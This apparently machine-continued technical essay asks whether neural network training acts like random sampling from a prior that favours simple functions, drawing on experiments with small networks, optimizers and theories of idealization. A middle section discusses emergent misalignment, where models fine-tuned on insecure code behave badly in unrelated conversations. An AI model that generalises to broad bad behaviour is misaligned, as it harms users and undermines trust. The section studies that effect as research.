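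The lead shrinks as the data grow, as Pakman and colleagues expected. They also tried a wider network and a deeper one on both datasets, and the lead shrank in every case except the deeper network on MNIST. There it fell to 8.3 points at 300 images and then rose to 12.6 at 600. That network's accuracy varied by four to six points between training runs, so the rise may be noise. When each training step used a small batch of images, the lead rose slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six cases, but by less than the variation between runs. The lead clearly falls from 30 images to 300 in every case, but the trend beyond 300 is less certain.

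A lead measured in percentage points also has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The ratio of the sampled networks' errors to the trained networks' errors doesn't have this problem. It rose on MNIST, from 1.7 with 30 images to 2.2 with 600, but fell on Fashion-MNIST. So the evidence that sampling catches up with training is good for Fashion-MNIST but doubtful for MNIST.

The amount of data alone also seems unlikely to explain the earlier disagreement. Pakman and colleagues attribute Yang's results to larger training sets, but Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of sampling also depends on the width of the network. In Pakman's experiments, sampling never performed as well as training, even with 600 images.

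Pakman and colleagues used small networks whose weights could take only two values, and they acknowledge that this setup is unlike ordinary practice. They present the study as a way to isolate a geometric effect, not as a model of large-scale training.

### Measuring the region around a trained network

Even the Wang-Landau method is impractical for a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and estimate how much of the surrounding weight space behaves like it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 that random starting weights would land in this region.

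Scherlis and Belrose's procedure picks a random direction in the space of weights and moves along it until the network's outputs have changed by more than a set amount. If the distance is r and there are n weights, that direction contributes to the volume in proportion to r^n, which makes the estimate very sensitive to a few long directions. With only 1,000 weights, a direction 1% longer than another counts about 21,000 times as much, and random directions almost always miss the longest ones. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample more often from flat directions, where the outputs change slowly, and correct for the uneven sampling. This raises the estimates a great deal, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close they are to the true volumes.

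They consider the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, that training draws from the Bayesian posterior, "likely false for real-world neural networks". One reason is that gradient descent settles much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so it doesn't spread evenly over a region of low loss. They find it more plausible that, among separate regions, the probability of training ending in each one is roughly proportional to its volume.

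One test used an image classifier trained to fit its training data while doing badly on a second set of images. This classifier occupied a smaller region of parameter space than a normally trained one. The volume hypothesis predicts this result, but comparing two regions can't establish that the probability of training ending in a region is proportional to the region's size. Many small regions could also have more total volume than one large region.

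Fan, Sandlund and Ko used a similar measurement in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) to study the effect of the amount of training data. They trained some networks on all 60,000 MNIST training images and others on only 60, then measured how far they could move each network's weights before its loss on the 60 images became too high. The networks trained on 60 images were in much larger regions of low loss, but their test accuracy was about 68%, compared with 98% for those trained on all the images. Very accurate solutions therefore exist among the weight settings that fit the 60 images, but they occupy little of the volume, and training on 60 images doesn't find them.

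More data changes which regions are large. As Fan and colleagues added images, nearly all the regions shrank, and those around the less accurate networks shrank fastest. For one type of network on MNIST, the farthest they could move the weights within a region was proportional to D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training images, so using ten times as many images shortens this distance by about a third. In a network with 1,000 weights, that alone would reduce the region's volume by a factor of more than 10^180.

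The phrase "volume hypothesis" covers two claims. Fan and colleagues mainly use it to mean that training finds large regions, and their image experiments support that at every dataset size. The second claim is that most of the volume belongs to networks that generalize well, and their results with 60 images count against it. So do the results of Pakman and colleagues, whose typical sampled network classified fewer than a third of the test images correctly after fitting 30 MNIST images.

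Even the claim that training finds large regions had exceptions. On a spiral-shaped dataset and on modular addition, training with enough data led to regions smaller than others the researchers knew of. Fan and colleagues suggest that many such small regions may together take up a lot of space. That could be right, but the hypothesis is hard to refute if large regions count as evidence for it and small ones can always be explained by assuming there are many more that nobody has found.

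Researchers also use modular addition to study grokking, the delayed generalization described earlier. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares grokking to a liquid that cools too quickly and gets stuck as a glass. In this comparison, gradient descent traps the network in a solution that doesn't generalize, even though generalizing solutions have higher entropy. Fan and colleagues found that the region around the network steadily shrank as the network learned to generalize. The two findings are compatible if there are many generalizing solutions, each with little room around it, but nobody has shown this.

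### Networks that agree on every input

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in ways that matter later. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared two small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. One was trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, and the other was found with a version of the Wang-Landau method for continuous weights. The two networks' weights had the same overall size, and both networks gave the right answer for all 4,489 pairs of numbers, including the half left out of the training data. The simplicity prior's formula does not distinguish between them.

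The researchers then trained both networks on the original examples together with 500 new ones that had random answers. Both memorized the new examples and kept getting the original training pairs right. But on the original pairs held back from training, the AdamW network's accuracy fell to about 75%, while the sampled network's stayed at about 95%. The gap almost vanished when the new examples were also additions, with the remainder after division by 37 as the answer.

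The networks' weights also differed. Zhang and colleagues calculated the effective rank of each weight matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions it makes substantial use of. In one matrix of the attention layer, the effective rank was 2.2 for the AdamW network and 96.8 for the sampled one, out of a possible 128. They suspect the sampled network resists forgetting because it spreads its knowledge over more directions, but they say this is only a correlation so far.

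The researchers repeated the second round of training ten times, but always from the same two networks, so the result might partly reflect that choice of pair. The sampled network also started with a higher training loss, about 0.37 compared with 0.14. Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution when reasoning about language models, which developers usually train in several stages. Random sampling could correctly predict a network's behavior after the first stage but be misleading about what remains of that behavior after the second.

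### Predictions beyond the test data

Most of these experiments compare accuracy, or individual answers, on test examples of the same kind as the training data. For such examples, they justify a limited use of random sampling. When there are thousands of training examples with clean labels and the prior strongly favours one set of answers, sampling from the prior predicts quite well which answers small networks will give. With only a few dozen training examples, it badly underestimates the networks' accuracy.

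The size of the preference for one function over another also matters. In the first MNIST experiment, the trained and sampled frequencies of a common list typically differed by less than a factor of ten. If each frequency can be off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the odds between two lists can be off by up to a factor of a hundred, or 6.6 bits. An error that large could reverse a five-bit preference but not a ten-bit one. Nobody has measured the corresponding error for a language model, and it could be much larger.

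Many conclusions about AI systems concern situations that training never covered, such as how a system will act once it has powers it lacked during training. Experiments on ordinary test data can't settle these conclusions, however closely random sampling and gradient descent agree on that data. In the fruit example, the colour rule and the texture rule give the same answers on every ordinary test photograph, so a researcher who identifies functions by those answers would record the two rules as one function. Trained and sampled networks would appear to match almost perfectly, even though gradient descent had changed the odds between the rules by a factor of 31.

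Researchers could look for such a difference with existing methods. For example, they could print the zeros in red and the sevens in green, use guess and check to find networks that fit 16 of these images, and train other networks by gradient descent. They would then show both groups red sevens and count how many networks in each group classify them by colour and how many by shape. The scale of the starting weights would make a good control because it has no effect on guess and check. If the prior determines which rule a network learns, changing the scale shouldn't affect which rule the trained networks learn either. But it might, since Peleg and Hein found that changing the scale changed accuracy on ordinary test images by almost 13 points.

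## Testing the measure of simplicity

Even if gradient descent found every function exactly as often as random sampling does, training would favour the functions that random weights produce most often, which need not be the ones with short programs. The simplicity prior assumes that they are the same. Researchers can test this assumption separately by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appears, without training anything.

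### An upper limit on probability

Valle Pérez and colleagues took a result that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for many kinds of random process and applied it to networks. If P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, then

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

where ≲ means "is at most roughly". The slope a sets how fast the limit falls with each extra bit of description length, and b moves the whole limit up or down. Both depend on the network's design and on how the weights are drawn, but not on f.

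The limit exists because any function that random weights produce often must have a short description. A program could contain the network's design, work out the probability of every function, and give the shortest labels to the most probable ones. With efficient labelling, a function of probability P gets a label of about log₂(1/P) bits, so a function that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a label of about 10 bits. If everything else in the program takes c bits, then

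K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c.

Rearranging this gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c), which is the limit with a = 1 and b = c. In experiments, researchers replace K with a rough measure and fit a and b to the data.

The limit is informative only if c is small compared with K(f), meaning that the network's design is much simpler than the functions in question. Many weight settings must also produce the same function, or the probabilities could not vary much. Valle Pérez and colleagues add that the theory describes only the form a bias would take and doesn't prove that a given network is biased.

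The limit implies that a function with a high probability must have a short description. A simple function can still be improbable, because random weights may hardly ever implement the short program that describes it.

Random draws seldom land on such exceptions. If a = 1 and b = 0, the limit for a function with a description length of K bits is 2^(−K). At most about 2^K functions have that length. At each length, the functions that are at least 2^20 times less probable than the limit therefore have a combined probability of at most about 2^K × 2^(−K−20) = 2^(−20), or one in a million. This makes the limit usable as an estimate for the functions that random networks typically produce, but not for one particular function, which may be an exception.

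### Stand-ins for description length

No program can calculate K(f) for every function, so Valle Pérez and colleagues measured Lempel-Ziv complexity instead, which comes from a method used in file compression. For functions with seven yes-or-no inputs, they wrote the 128 answers in a fixed order as a string of zeros and ones. The method divides the string into pieces from left to right, starting a new piece whenever a new pattern appears. Repetitive strings have fewer pieces than patternless ones, and so lower complexity.

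The network had two hidden layers of 40 units. In up to ten billion random draws, every function that appeared frequently had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The frequencies also followed Zipf's law, in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. Under the fitted formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, the second most common has half that probability, and the tenth has a tenth of it. If the law holds for the whole ranking, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

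Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, also reports Zipf's law for many models and datasets, and proves that a learner needs such a prior to learn efficiently. The law is closely related to a slope of 1. Roughly 2^K functions are simpler than a K-bit function, so if functions are ranked by description length, that function has rank about 2^K, and Zipf's law makes its probability roughly proportional to 2^(−K). But Zipf's law doesn't specify which functions rank first. Two architectures could both follow it and rank the functions differently, so the law by itself is not evidence that networks favour short programs.

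Lempel-Ziv complexity can also differ greatly from description length. For example, a function with 20 yes-or-no inputs could have the first 1,048,576 binary digits of π as its answers. A short program can calculate these digits, but a standard compressor can't shorten them any more than it could random digits. Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on the order of the answers. Swapping two of the inputs rearranges the string of answers and can change its complexity, although random weights produce both versions of the function equally often.

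Valle Pérez and colleagues tried other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for a function and the sensitivity of its answers to changes in the inputs. A function's probability was correlated with all of them, but the measures gave conflicting results for some functions. For a network that labels photographs, they used an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. The two experiments therefore support different biases towards simplicity, one towards compressible functions and the other towards functions with few boundaries.

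### Changing the strength of the bias

A correlation between simplicity and probability doesn't show that the bias toward simplicity makes trained networks generalize. Earlier researchers couldn't change this bias much, so some other property of the networks could have been responsible, as Mingard and colleagues point out. They found a way to change the bias in networks whose units use the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

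They drew the starting weights from a bell curve and varied its spread. When the spread is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where two similar inputs stay similar or become more alike as they pass through the layers. When the spread is large, the network is in a chaotic regime, where a slight difference between two inputs grows with each layer until the outputs are nearly unrelated. A chaotic network's answers therefore look more like a random string. With infinitely many layers, the chaotic network's prior is uniform and the bias is gone.

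The main experiments used ten layers of 40 units and spreads from 1 to 8. At a spread of 1, the slope is close to 1, and the network produces functions of every complexity about equally often. At a spread of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complicated functions are so numerous that this advantage doesn't outweigh their number.

If the slope is a, the functions of K bits have a combined weight of about 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K). At a slope of 0.8, the 100-bit functions together outweigh the 30-bit functions by about 16,000 to 1 (2^14) before the network sees any data. Repeating the rough count from the first section gives the number of training labels needed for a single 30-bit function to outweigh all the wrong ones.

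| Slope | Labels needed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 81 |
| 0 | All of them |

A learner with 64 labels would thus find the function at the first two slopes but not at the others. The figures are crude, but they show why a modest change in the slope can determine whether a network generalizes.

Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, starting from 1,000 sets of random weights for each target function, and tested them on the other 64. Both the ordered and the chaotic networks fitted the training labels perfectly. On simple targets, the chaotic networks made many more mistakes on the unseen inputs than the ordered ones did. The chaotic networks typically learned functions more complicated than the target, while the ordered networks learned simpler ones. On very complicated targets, both did badly, as one would expect if the ordered networks'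 advantage came from a preference for simplicity.

This is a better test of whether the bias matters than swapping one training method for another, because the experimenters varied the supposed cause by degrees and could predict where it would stop helping. But the spread of the starting weights may affect more than the prior. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, larger starting weights hurt gradient descent but not guess and check. The chaotic networks might have done badly for a similar reason.

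A second part of the study helps separate these explanations. A function that gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about 0.1% of the time. At each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they found, then multiplied the average by the share of random networks at that level. The result is a prediction, made without gradient descent, of how complex the learned functions will be.

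The prediction captured the main trends in what trained networks learned for three targets, training sets of 32, 64 and 100 examples, and both spreads. Using one function or fifty at each level instead of five made little difference. The prediction should have failed for the chaotic networks if large starting weights worsened generalization mainly by disrupting gradient descent. It did not, so the prior makes a real difference to generalization on these tasks. However, the prediction only concerns levels of complexity, and two functions at the same level can behave very differently on new inputs.

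Mingard and colleagues also trained wider tanh networks on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Test error rose with the spread of the weights and with the number of layers, both of which make networks more chaotic. On MNIST, the gap in error between less and more chaotic networks narrowed when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the labels, which makes the target more complicated. They couldn't calculate the same prediction for images, so the spread's effect on gradient descent could still explain the image results.

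The researchers could not make the bias much stronger than in ordinary networks, so their experiments show only what happens when it weakens. They also do not suggest that this bias explains everything about larger systems. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds.

### How the ranking depends on the measure

One of the simplest functions to program can be among the hardest for a network to produce. Mingard shows this with a small network whose first-layer weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks one condition, such as "input 1 is on and input 3 is off", and inputs with a weight of 0 don't affect the unit. If any condition holds, the network gives one answer, chosen in advance by a coin flip, and otherwise it gives the opposite answer.

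Consider such a network with four inputs and eight hidden units. Parity, which answers yes if an odd number of inputs are on, takes only a short program. But changing any single input changes the answer, so no unit can ignore an input. The network needs eight different conditions, each of which specifies all four inputs. Since every unit has 3^4 = 81 possible settings, random weights produce parity with probability

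8!/81^8 ≈ 2 × 10^(−11).

There are 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no inputs, so their average probability is 1/65,536. Parity is about 700,000 times less probable than that. Mingard found all but 631 of the functions in a hundred million random draws, and parity was among those missing.

The length of the shortest list of conditions, measured by the number of inputs in it, is a better predictor of probability in this network. This length equals the number of first-layer weights that must differ from zero, so it measures how many parameters the function uses. For networks with three or four inputs, probability followed this measure closely and Lempel-Ziv complexity much less closely. With seven inputs, Mingard could not draw enough samples to compare the two measures properly.

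The next table ranks several functions of seven inputs by each measure. Sensitivity is the average number of inputs that would each change the answer if switched. It is closely related to frequency, because a sensitive function's answers vary rapidly as the inputs change. The last column is a rough guide to running time.

| Function | Program length | Length of the list of conditions | Sensitivity | Inputs a program may have to read |
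|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer no | Very short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first input | Very short | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Are all seven on? | Short | 7 | 0.11 | 7 |
| Is an odd number on? | Short | 448 | 7 | 7 |
| A typical patternless function | About 128 bits | Less than 448 | About 3.5 | 7 |

Parity is much simpler than a patternless function when measured by program length, but more complicated when measured by the list of conditions or by sensitivity. Running time hardly distinguishes them, since a program can look up an answer in a table about as fast as it can count to seven. The ranking of simpler functions also depends on the measure. Copying the first input takes a shorter list than checking whether all seven are on, but it is nine times as sensitive. Singular learning theory offers another measure, based on how fast the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the required loss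 falls.

These differences affect what networks learn. The networks that Mingard sampled, which all fitted the training data, never learned the parity of six or seven inputs. For seven inputs, extra training examples made the predictions worse, probably because all the nearest neighbours of an unseen input have the opposite answer. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, helped with smaller parities. With it, the sampler learned the parity of four of the seven inputs perfectly, using the shortest possible list of conditions, which has eight.

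A different architecture could have a different order. A network that reads its inputs one at a time and remembers a single bit can calculate parity by repeating one small step. So evidence about the order has to come from networks like the ones the conclusion is about.

### When the choice of language matters

Program length also depends on the programming language, and the invariance theorem shows when this can't affect a comparison. Suppose that an interpreter for language A written in B takes c₁ bits, and an interpreter for B written in A takes c₂ bits. If f is d bits shorter than g in A, then in B it is shorter by at least

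d − c₁ − c₂.

Changing the language can't reverse the order if the gap is larger than the combined length of the two interpreters. In the first section's example, the constants were 1 and 19 bits and the gap was 10 bits, so a change of language could reverse the order, and it did. Interpreters for ordinary programming languages take thousands of bits. Two ordinary languages will often give the same order when the gap is much smaller than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Collecting more data doesn't help if both programs fit it, because neither the gap nor the constants change.

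A suitable measure can make any network's bias count as a preference for simplicity, as with Sterkenburg's custom-built languages. If the length of f is defined as log₂(1/P(f)), every network has a slope of exactly 1, including the chaotic ones that generalize badly. The claim that networks favour simple functions is therefore empirical only if researchers choose the measure without using the probabilities they want to explain. Lempel-Ziv complexity meets this requirement, and so does the length of a list of conditions, although the latter suits one unusual architecture.

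### The objection that networks have a fixed size

Nora Belrose has questioned whether program length applies to networks at all. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Belrose and Quintin Pope, Belrose argued that deep learning adjusts the weights of one circuit, whose structure, size and running time engineers fix beforehand, rather than searching through programs or circuits of different lengths. Belrose concluded that priors favouring short programs, small circuits or fast programs do not apply. In another discussion, Belrose accepted that networks have some bias towards simplicity, but said that Solomonoff's prior was not the relevant notion.

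Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that it is easy to restrict the mathematics to algorithms of a fixed size. He agreed that Solomonoff induction is wrong about networks in many ways, and recommended replacing it with the most realistic prior that people can still reason about. Belrose asked for an example in which all the programs have the same length.

Padding can make a random program more likely to compute a simple function. Suppose that every program is 1,000 bits long and that the computer ignores whatever comes after the instructions. If the instructions for a function take 30 bits, the other 970 can be anything, so 2^970 of the 2^1,000 programs compute that function in this way. A random program is one of these with probability 2^(−30), the same weight as in the simplicity prior. A neural network's weights can work like this too. In Mingard's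 small network, a function that puts few conditions on the weights leaves many of them free to vary, while parity determines all 32 first-layer weights except for the order of the units.

Hubinger is therefore right that a fixed size doesn't rule out a simplicity prior. But Belrose has a good objection to counting bits in an ordinary programming language and applying the result to a network. The relevant measure for a network is how tightly a function constrains the weights, and parity shows how far this can differ from program length. Loops are another likely source of error. A programmer can repeat an instruction a thousand times while adding almost nothing to the program's length, but a network with fixed layers may need separate weights for each repetition. Language models can partly get around this by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, since they run the same circuit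 again for each word.

### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

Researchers can't list every function a language model can compute, but they can make a smaller comparison using fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, sometimes behaves badly in unrelated conversations too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

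At least two rules fit training examples of insecure code: "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general". The narrow rule takes longer to state in ordinary English if it also requires the model to behave well outside code, because it then needs a condition separating code from everything else. A preference for short descriptions could therefore explain why models learn the general rule. This is a promising case for the simplicity prior, because most people would not have expected models to learn that rule.

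However, the upper limit on probability is of little use here. It is derived by assuming that the starting point is much simpler than the functions in question, but fine-tuning starts from a model with billions of trained weights. The relevant quantity is the number of bits needed to describe each rule to someone who already has that model, which can't be determined by comparing descriptions of the rules in English. If the model already represents "bad behaviour" as a single feature, the general rule may take very few extra bits. If it represents "bad behaviour in code" just as directly, the narrow rule could be equally short.

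Experiments suggest that the general solution is easy to reach. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including methods that change very few parameters. One of these adds a single rank-one matrix to the model's weights. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that takes 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The general solution is therefore simple in the sense that it needs few parameters. To show that it is simpler than the narrow solution, researchers would also have to measure how many parameters the narrow one needs.

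*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 ways of varying the step size during training, using one model and one narrow domain, to see whether any would avoid the general solution. None improved behaviour in other domains without raising the training loss, so none led the model to a narrow solution that fitted the examples as well. If the preference for the general solution came from one particular schedule, at least some of the others should have removed it. But all 29 were forms of gradient descent, so the experiment doesn't show whether random sampling would have the same preference.

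*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes three lines of research that attribute emergent misalignment to something other than simplicity: a misaligned persona already latent in the model, the intentions or context that the examples imply, or properties of the training process. It regards the question as open. Some of these explanations may be compatible with simplicity. If a model already contains a misaligned persona, strengthening it could be the shortest change that fits the data, and the persona would then partly explain why the general solution is simple.

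Researchers would need to fix a measure of simplicity in advance, such as the size of the smallest change to the weights that reaches a given training loss. They could find this size for the general rule and for the narrow rule, and predict that models will learn whichever rule needs the smaller change. They could then penalize large changes more heavily, which should make models learn that rule more often if this kind of simplicity is the cause. They would need to test several sets of examples, preferably including some for which the narrow rule needs the smaller change. If models learned the general rule even on those sets, this kind of simplicity would not be the explanation.

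The outcome also needs careful measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the standard measurement changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with different judges or thresholds. This measurement also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A model that gives bad medical advice because fine-tuning damaged its knowledge hasn't learned a general rule to behave badly.

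### What a claim about simplicity has to establish

Anyone who argues that training will favour one function because it is simpler has to name the measure of simplicity and give evidence that networks of the relevant kind favour functions that are simple by that measure. Preferably, the evidence comes from an experiment that varies the strength of this bias. For program length, the best such evidence comes from small networks and uses Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in. It may not carry over to a comparison between two goals in a language model.

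How much simpler one function is than another matters as much as which one is simpler. Suppose someone estimates that f is 40 bits simpler than g. Taken at face value, the formula makes f about a trillion times as probable. If the slope is 0.8, the advantage is only 32 bits. If f is also one of the exceptions and lies 20 bits below the upper limit, while g lies close to it, 12 bits remain. If gradient descent can also change the odds by a factor of a hundred, as the MNIST comparison allowed for common functions, that removes another 6.6 bits and leaves about 5.4, or odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of f.

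These figures are invented except for the last correction, and the errors could also go the other way. But the same corrections would reverse a 10-bit advantage, making g more than 100,000 times as probable as f. The search program's 700-bit advantage in the maze example would still exceed 500 bits, provided that the network's own measure of simplicity agrees with program length about searching and memorizing.

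## Restoring the omitted features of training

Subtracting bits to correct for what a formula leaves out follows an old way of justifying false models. Ernan McMullin argued in 1985 that scientists can trust an idealized model if they can add the omitted features back and its results hold up or improve. Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity, although an electron in a low orbit moves fast enough for relativity to matter slightly. When Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity in 1916, the extended theory predicted a fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines that physicists had already observed. For slow electrons it gave Bohr's energy levels again, so Bohr's results didn't depend on leaving relativity out.

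McMullin distinguished features that modellers knowingly leave out from features they haven't specified yet. Modellers who use the simplicity prior knowingly leave out gradient descent and haven't yet specified the programming language.

McMullin also thought that successful corrections show the original model captured something real, since otherwise the added details wouldn't help. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, calls this "a cheap way out". The complaint is fair for a single successful correction, which could be luck, but a long run of them would be harder to explain if the model had got nothing right.

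Luo and Chua quote a stricter rule from the philosopher John Earman, who proposed that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when physicists remove the idealizations. The rule can't show that an effect is genuine, because an effect that survives the removal of one false assumption may still depend on another.

### Carbon dioxide in a large and a small container

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of n moles of gas to its temperature T, with R a constant. The van der Waals equation adds back two features that this law leaves out, the size of the molecules and the attraction between them:

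(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

Here b is the room that a mole of molecules takes up, and a measures how strongly they attract one another. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law again. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 bar·litre²/mole² and b is about 0.0427 litres per mole. For one mole at 300 K, the pressures are:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | With molecular size only | With size and attraction |
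|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.999 bar | 0.994 bar |
| 0.25 litres | 99.8 bar | 120.3 bar | 62.1 bar |

Compared with the full equation, the ideal gas law is about 0.4% too high in the large container and about 60% too high in the small one. The result of applying Earman's rule therefore depends on the volume. The ideal gas law implies that halving the volume doubles the pressure. According to the van der Waals equation, going from 50 litres to 25 multiplies the pressure by 1.996, but going from 0.5 litres to 0.25 multiplies it by only 1.55.

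In the small container, restoring only the size of the molecules would have moved the calculated pressure from 99.8 bar to 120.3 bar, further from the better answer. Restoring one feature at a time shows what each feature does, but a partly corrected model can be worse than the original.

### Whether there is anything to return to

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object that many modellers never had a full picture to simplify. Modellers often start with something simple, perhaps a template borrowed from another field. For example, the economist Frank Knight gave his model of a rational consumer perfect knowledge and foresight. Knight later described this consumer as a slot machine with no reasoning power, so an economist who wanted to make the model more realistic by adding uncertainty would first have to work out how the consumer thinks.

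The simplicity prior has a similar history. Solomonoff started from programs and coin flips in 1964, not from a detailed account of gradient descent. His formula never had a term for step size, so theorists who want to include it can't just restore a missing term. They have to decide how step size would enter the formula, and may need a different formula. Knuuttila and Morgan add that omitted factors can depend on one another, and that factors too small to matter separately can matter together. Like Rice, they also doubt that the parts of a model can always be separated.

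Potochnik calls idealizations unchecked because scientists put little effort into removing them or controlling their influence, and because some are permanent, since people and computers can only handle so much detail. Luo and Chua reply that this counts only against a very demanding kind of check, which would show that everything left out is unimportant. Their own check compares the idealized model with a more realistic one and requires them to agree only in the respects that matter. For example, a stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but useless for studying facial expressions.

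This also answers Knuuttila and Morgan's objection, at least for training. Researchers can compare the simplicity prior with trained networks even though nobody derived the prior from those networks.

### Three ways to make the comparison

Luo and Chua describe three procedures. The most rigorous works within a single family of models by varying a number, as with a and b for gases. The assumption that training fits the data perfectly allows this. Let β set how heavily errors count, so that

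P(f | data) ∝ 2^(−K(f)−βL(f)).

As β grows without bound, the probability of functions that make errors goes to zero, which recovers the original formula. In the earlier example, one program has 100 bits and a loss of 40 bits, and the other has 160 bits and no loss. The shorter program is ahead by 60 − 40β bits, which is a lead of 20 bits when β is 1, a tie when β is 1.5, and a deficit of 60 bits when β is 3. A conclusion that depends on which program wins is safe only if the same program wins across the realistic range of β.

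Sometimes no such number exists, or the results jump as it changes. Scientists can then check whether different families of models share the same feature. The first models of black holes were perfectly symmetrical, and many physicists suspected that the singularity at the centre resulted from the symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities form under much more general conditions. Their theorems define a singularity differently, but the two definitions are close enough for most purposes. In the case of training, deep random networks and gradient descent from small starting weights both have a bias toward low-rank matrices. Wide two-layer random networks lack this bias, so the comparison supports the sampling model only for some network shapes.

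The last procedure compares predictions with measurements over a series of refinements and studies the errors that remain. Newton's theory at first predicted only about half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation a step further and the prediction matched the observed rate, which supported both the refinement and the theory. Some of the errors in Bohr's model remained after every refinement, and physicists abandoned it. The errors of random sampling also follow a pattern, since it predicted trained networks well when the labels were clean and badly when a fifth of them were random. A refinement would be worth keeping if it removed the error for partly random labels without worsening the predictions for clean ones.

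Most of the evidence about the features that follow is of this last kind, since researchers train real networks and change one thing.

### The choice of optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared three optimizers in networks with one hidden layer. Gradient descent with momentum carries over part of the previous step, Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and Muon adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole.

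One task was parity with noisy inputs, where the answer is the product of several plus and minus signs. All three optimizers did well with up to eight signs. With ten, accuracy was 84.8% for momentum, 78.1% for Adam and 75.0% for Muon. With thirteen or more, all three were near chance, although an ideal predictor would have been right at least 90% of the time. The simplicity prior gives the same prediction for every optimizer, so it can't be right about all three at ten signs. The failure of all three on longer parities is further evidence against program length as the measure of simplicity.

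Optimizers with similar average accuracy can differ on rare examples. In another task, the answer depended on one of three pairs of signs, and the pairs applied in 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples. Muon's overall accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than momentum's, but on the rarest pair Muon reached 67.6%, compared with 55.6% for momentum and 56.0% for Adam. Zhang and Liu then held the weights from irrelevant background inputs at their random starting values during training. All three optimizers improved to between 84% and 89% on the rarest pair, and Muon's lead over momentum disappeared.

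The effects of optimizers vary too much between tasks to correct the simplicity prior with one term per optimizer. In one task, the answer was the majority vote of 17 signs, and a misleading cue agreed with it in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. Reversing the cue changed 74% of the answers from networks trained with Muon and 58% of those from networks trained with Adam. In the task with three pairs, reversing a weaker cue changed only 7% of the answers from networks trained with Muon, a smaller share than for either of the other optimizers.

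When different optimizers reach the same accuracy, the limit may still come from training rather than from the network or the data. Zhang and Liu tried twenty optimizer configurations on a task where 3,044 of the 3,124 inputs were irrelevant, and every configuration got about 50% on the hardest half of the examples. When they froze the weights from the irrelevant inputs, accuracy on those examples rose to about 70% with each of the three main optimizers. Hiding the irrelevant inputs after training didn't help, because training had already adapted the weights to noise under every optimizer.

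The networks are small, and the researchers chose the step size and stopping point separately for each condition. The original formula assumes that all the networks fit their training data equally well, but they may not have. Such tuning is still better than using the same settings for every optimizer. In an earlier test with one shared step size, a version of Adam reached 45% while momentum reached 97%. That step size was fifty times Adam's usual default, so the comparison is weak evidence about Adam as engineers use it.

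### Early stopping

Engineers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, or keep the version of the network that did best on held-back examples. The simplest case suggests that stopping early resembles lowering β. In the single-layer network described earlier, a weight that starts at zero has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of the distance to its target by time t. A Bayesian learner with a comparable preference for small weights, and with the data counted t times, covers t/(1 + t). At t = 0.5 these fractions are 39% and 33%, and both approach 100% as t grows. A formula that omits training time can therefore partly account for early stopping, though the match is rough.

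The idealized model doesn't allow for a network changing its method partway through training, as a small transformer did when learning modular addition. Whether that network used a lookup table or a trigonometric procedure would have depended on when training stopped.

In other cases the stopping point makes no difference. In Zhang and Liu's task with thousands of irrelevant inputs, accuracy on the hardest examples peaked at 51–52% during ordinary training at every step size they tried, so the network had not learned the hard rule earlier in training and then lost it.

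### Random seeds

A seed is the number software uses to generate its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. Dependence on the seed doesn't by itself contradict the simplicity prior, because the formula gives a probability for each function. Training with many seeds shows how often each function appears, and the formula would be wrong only if those frequencies differed from its probabilities.

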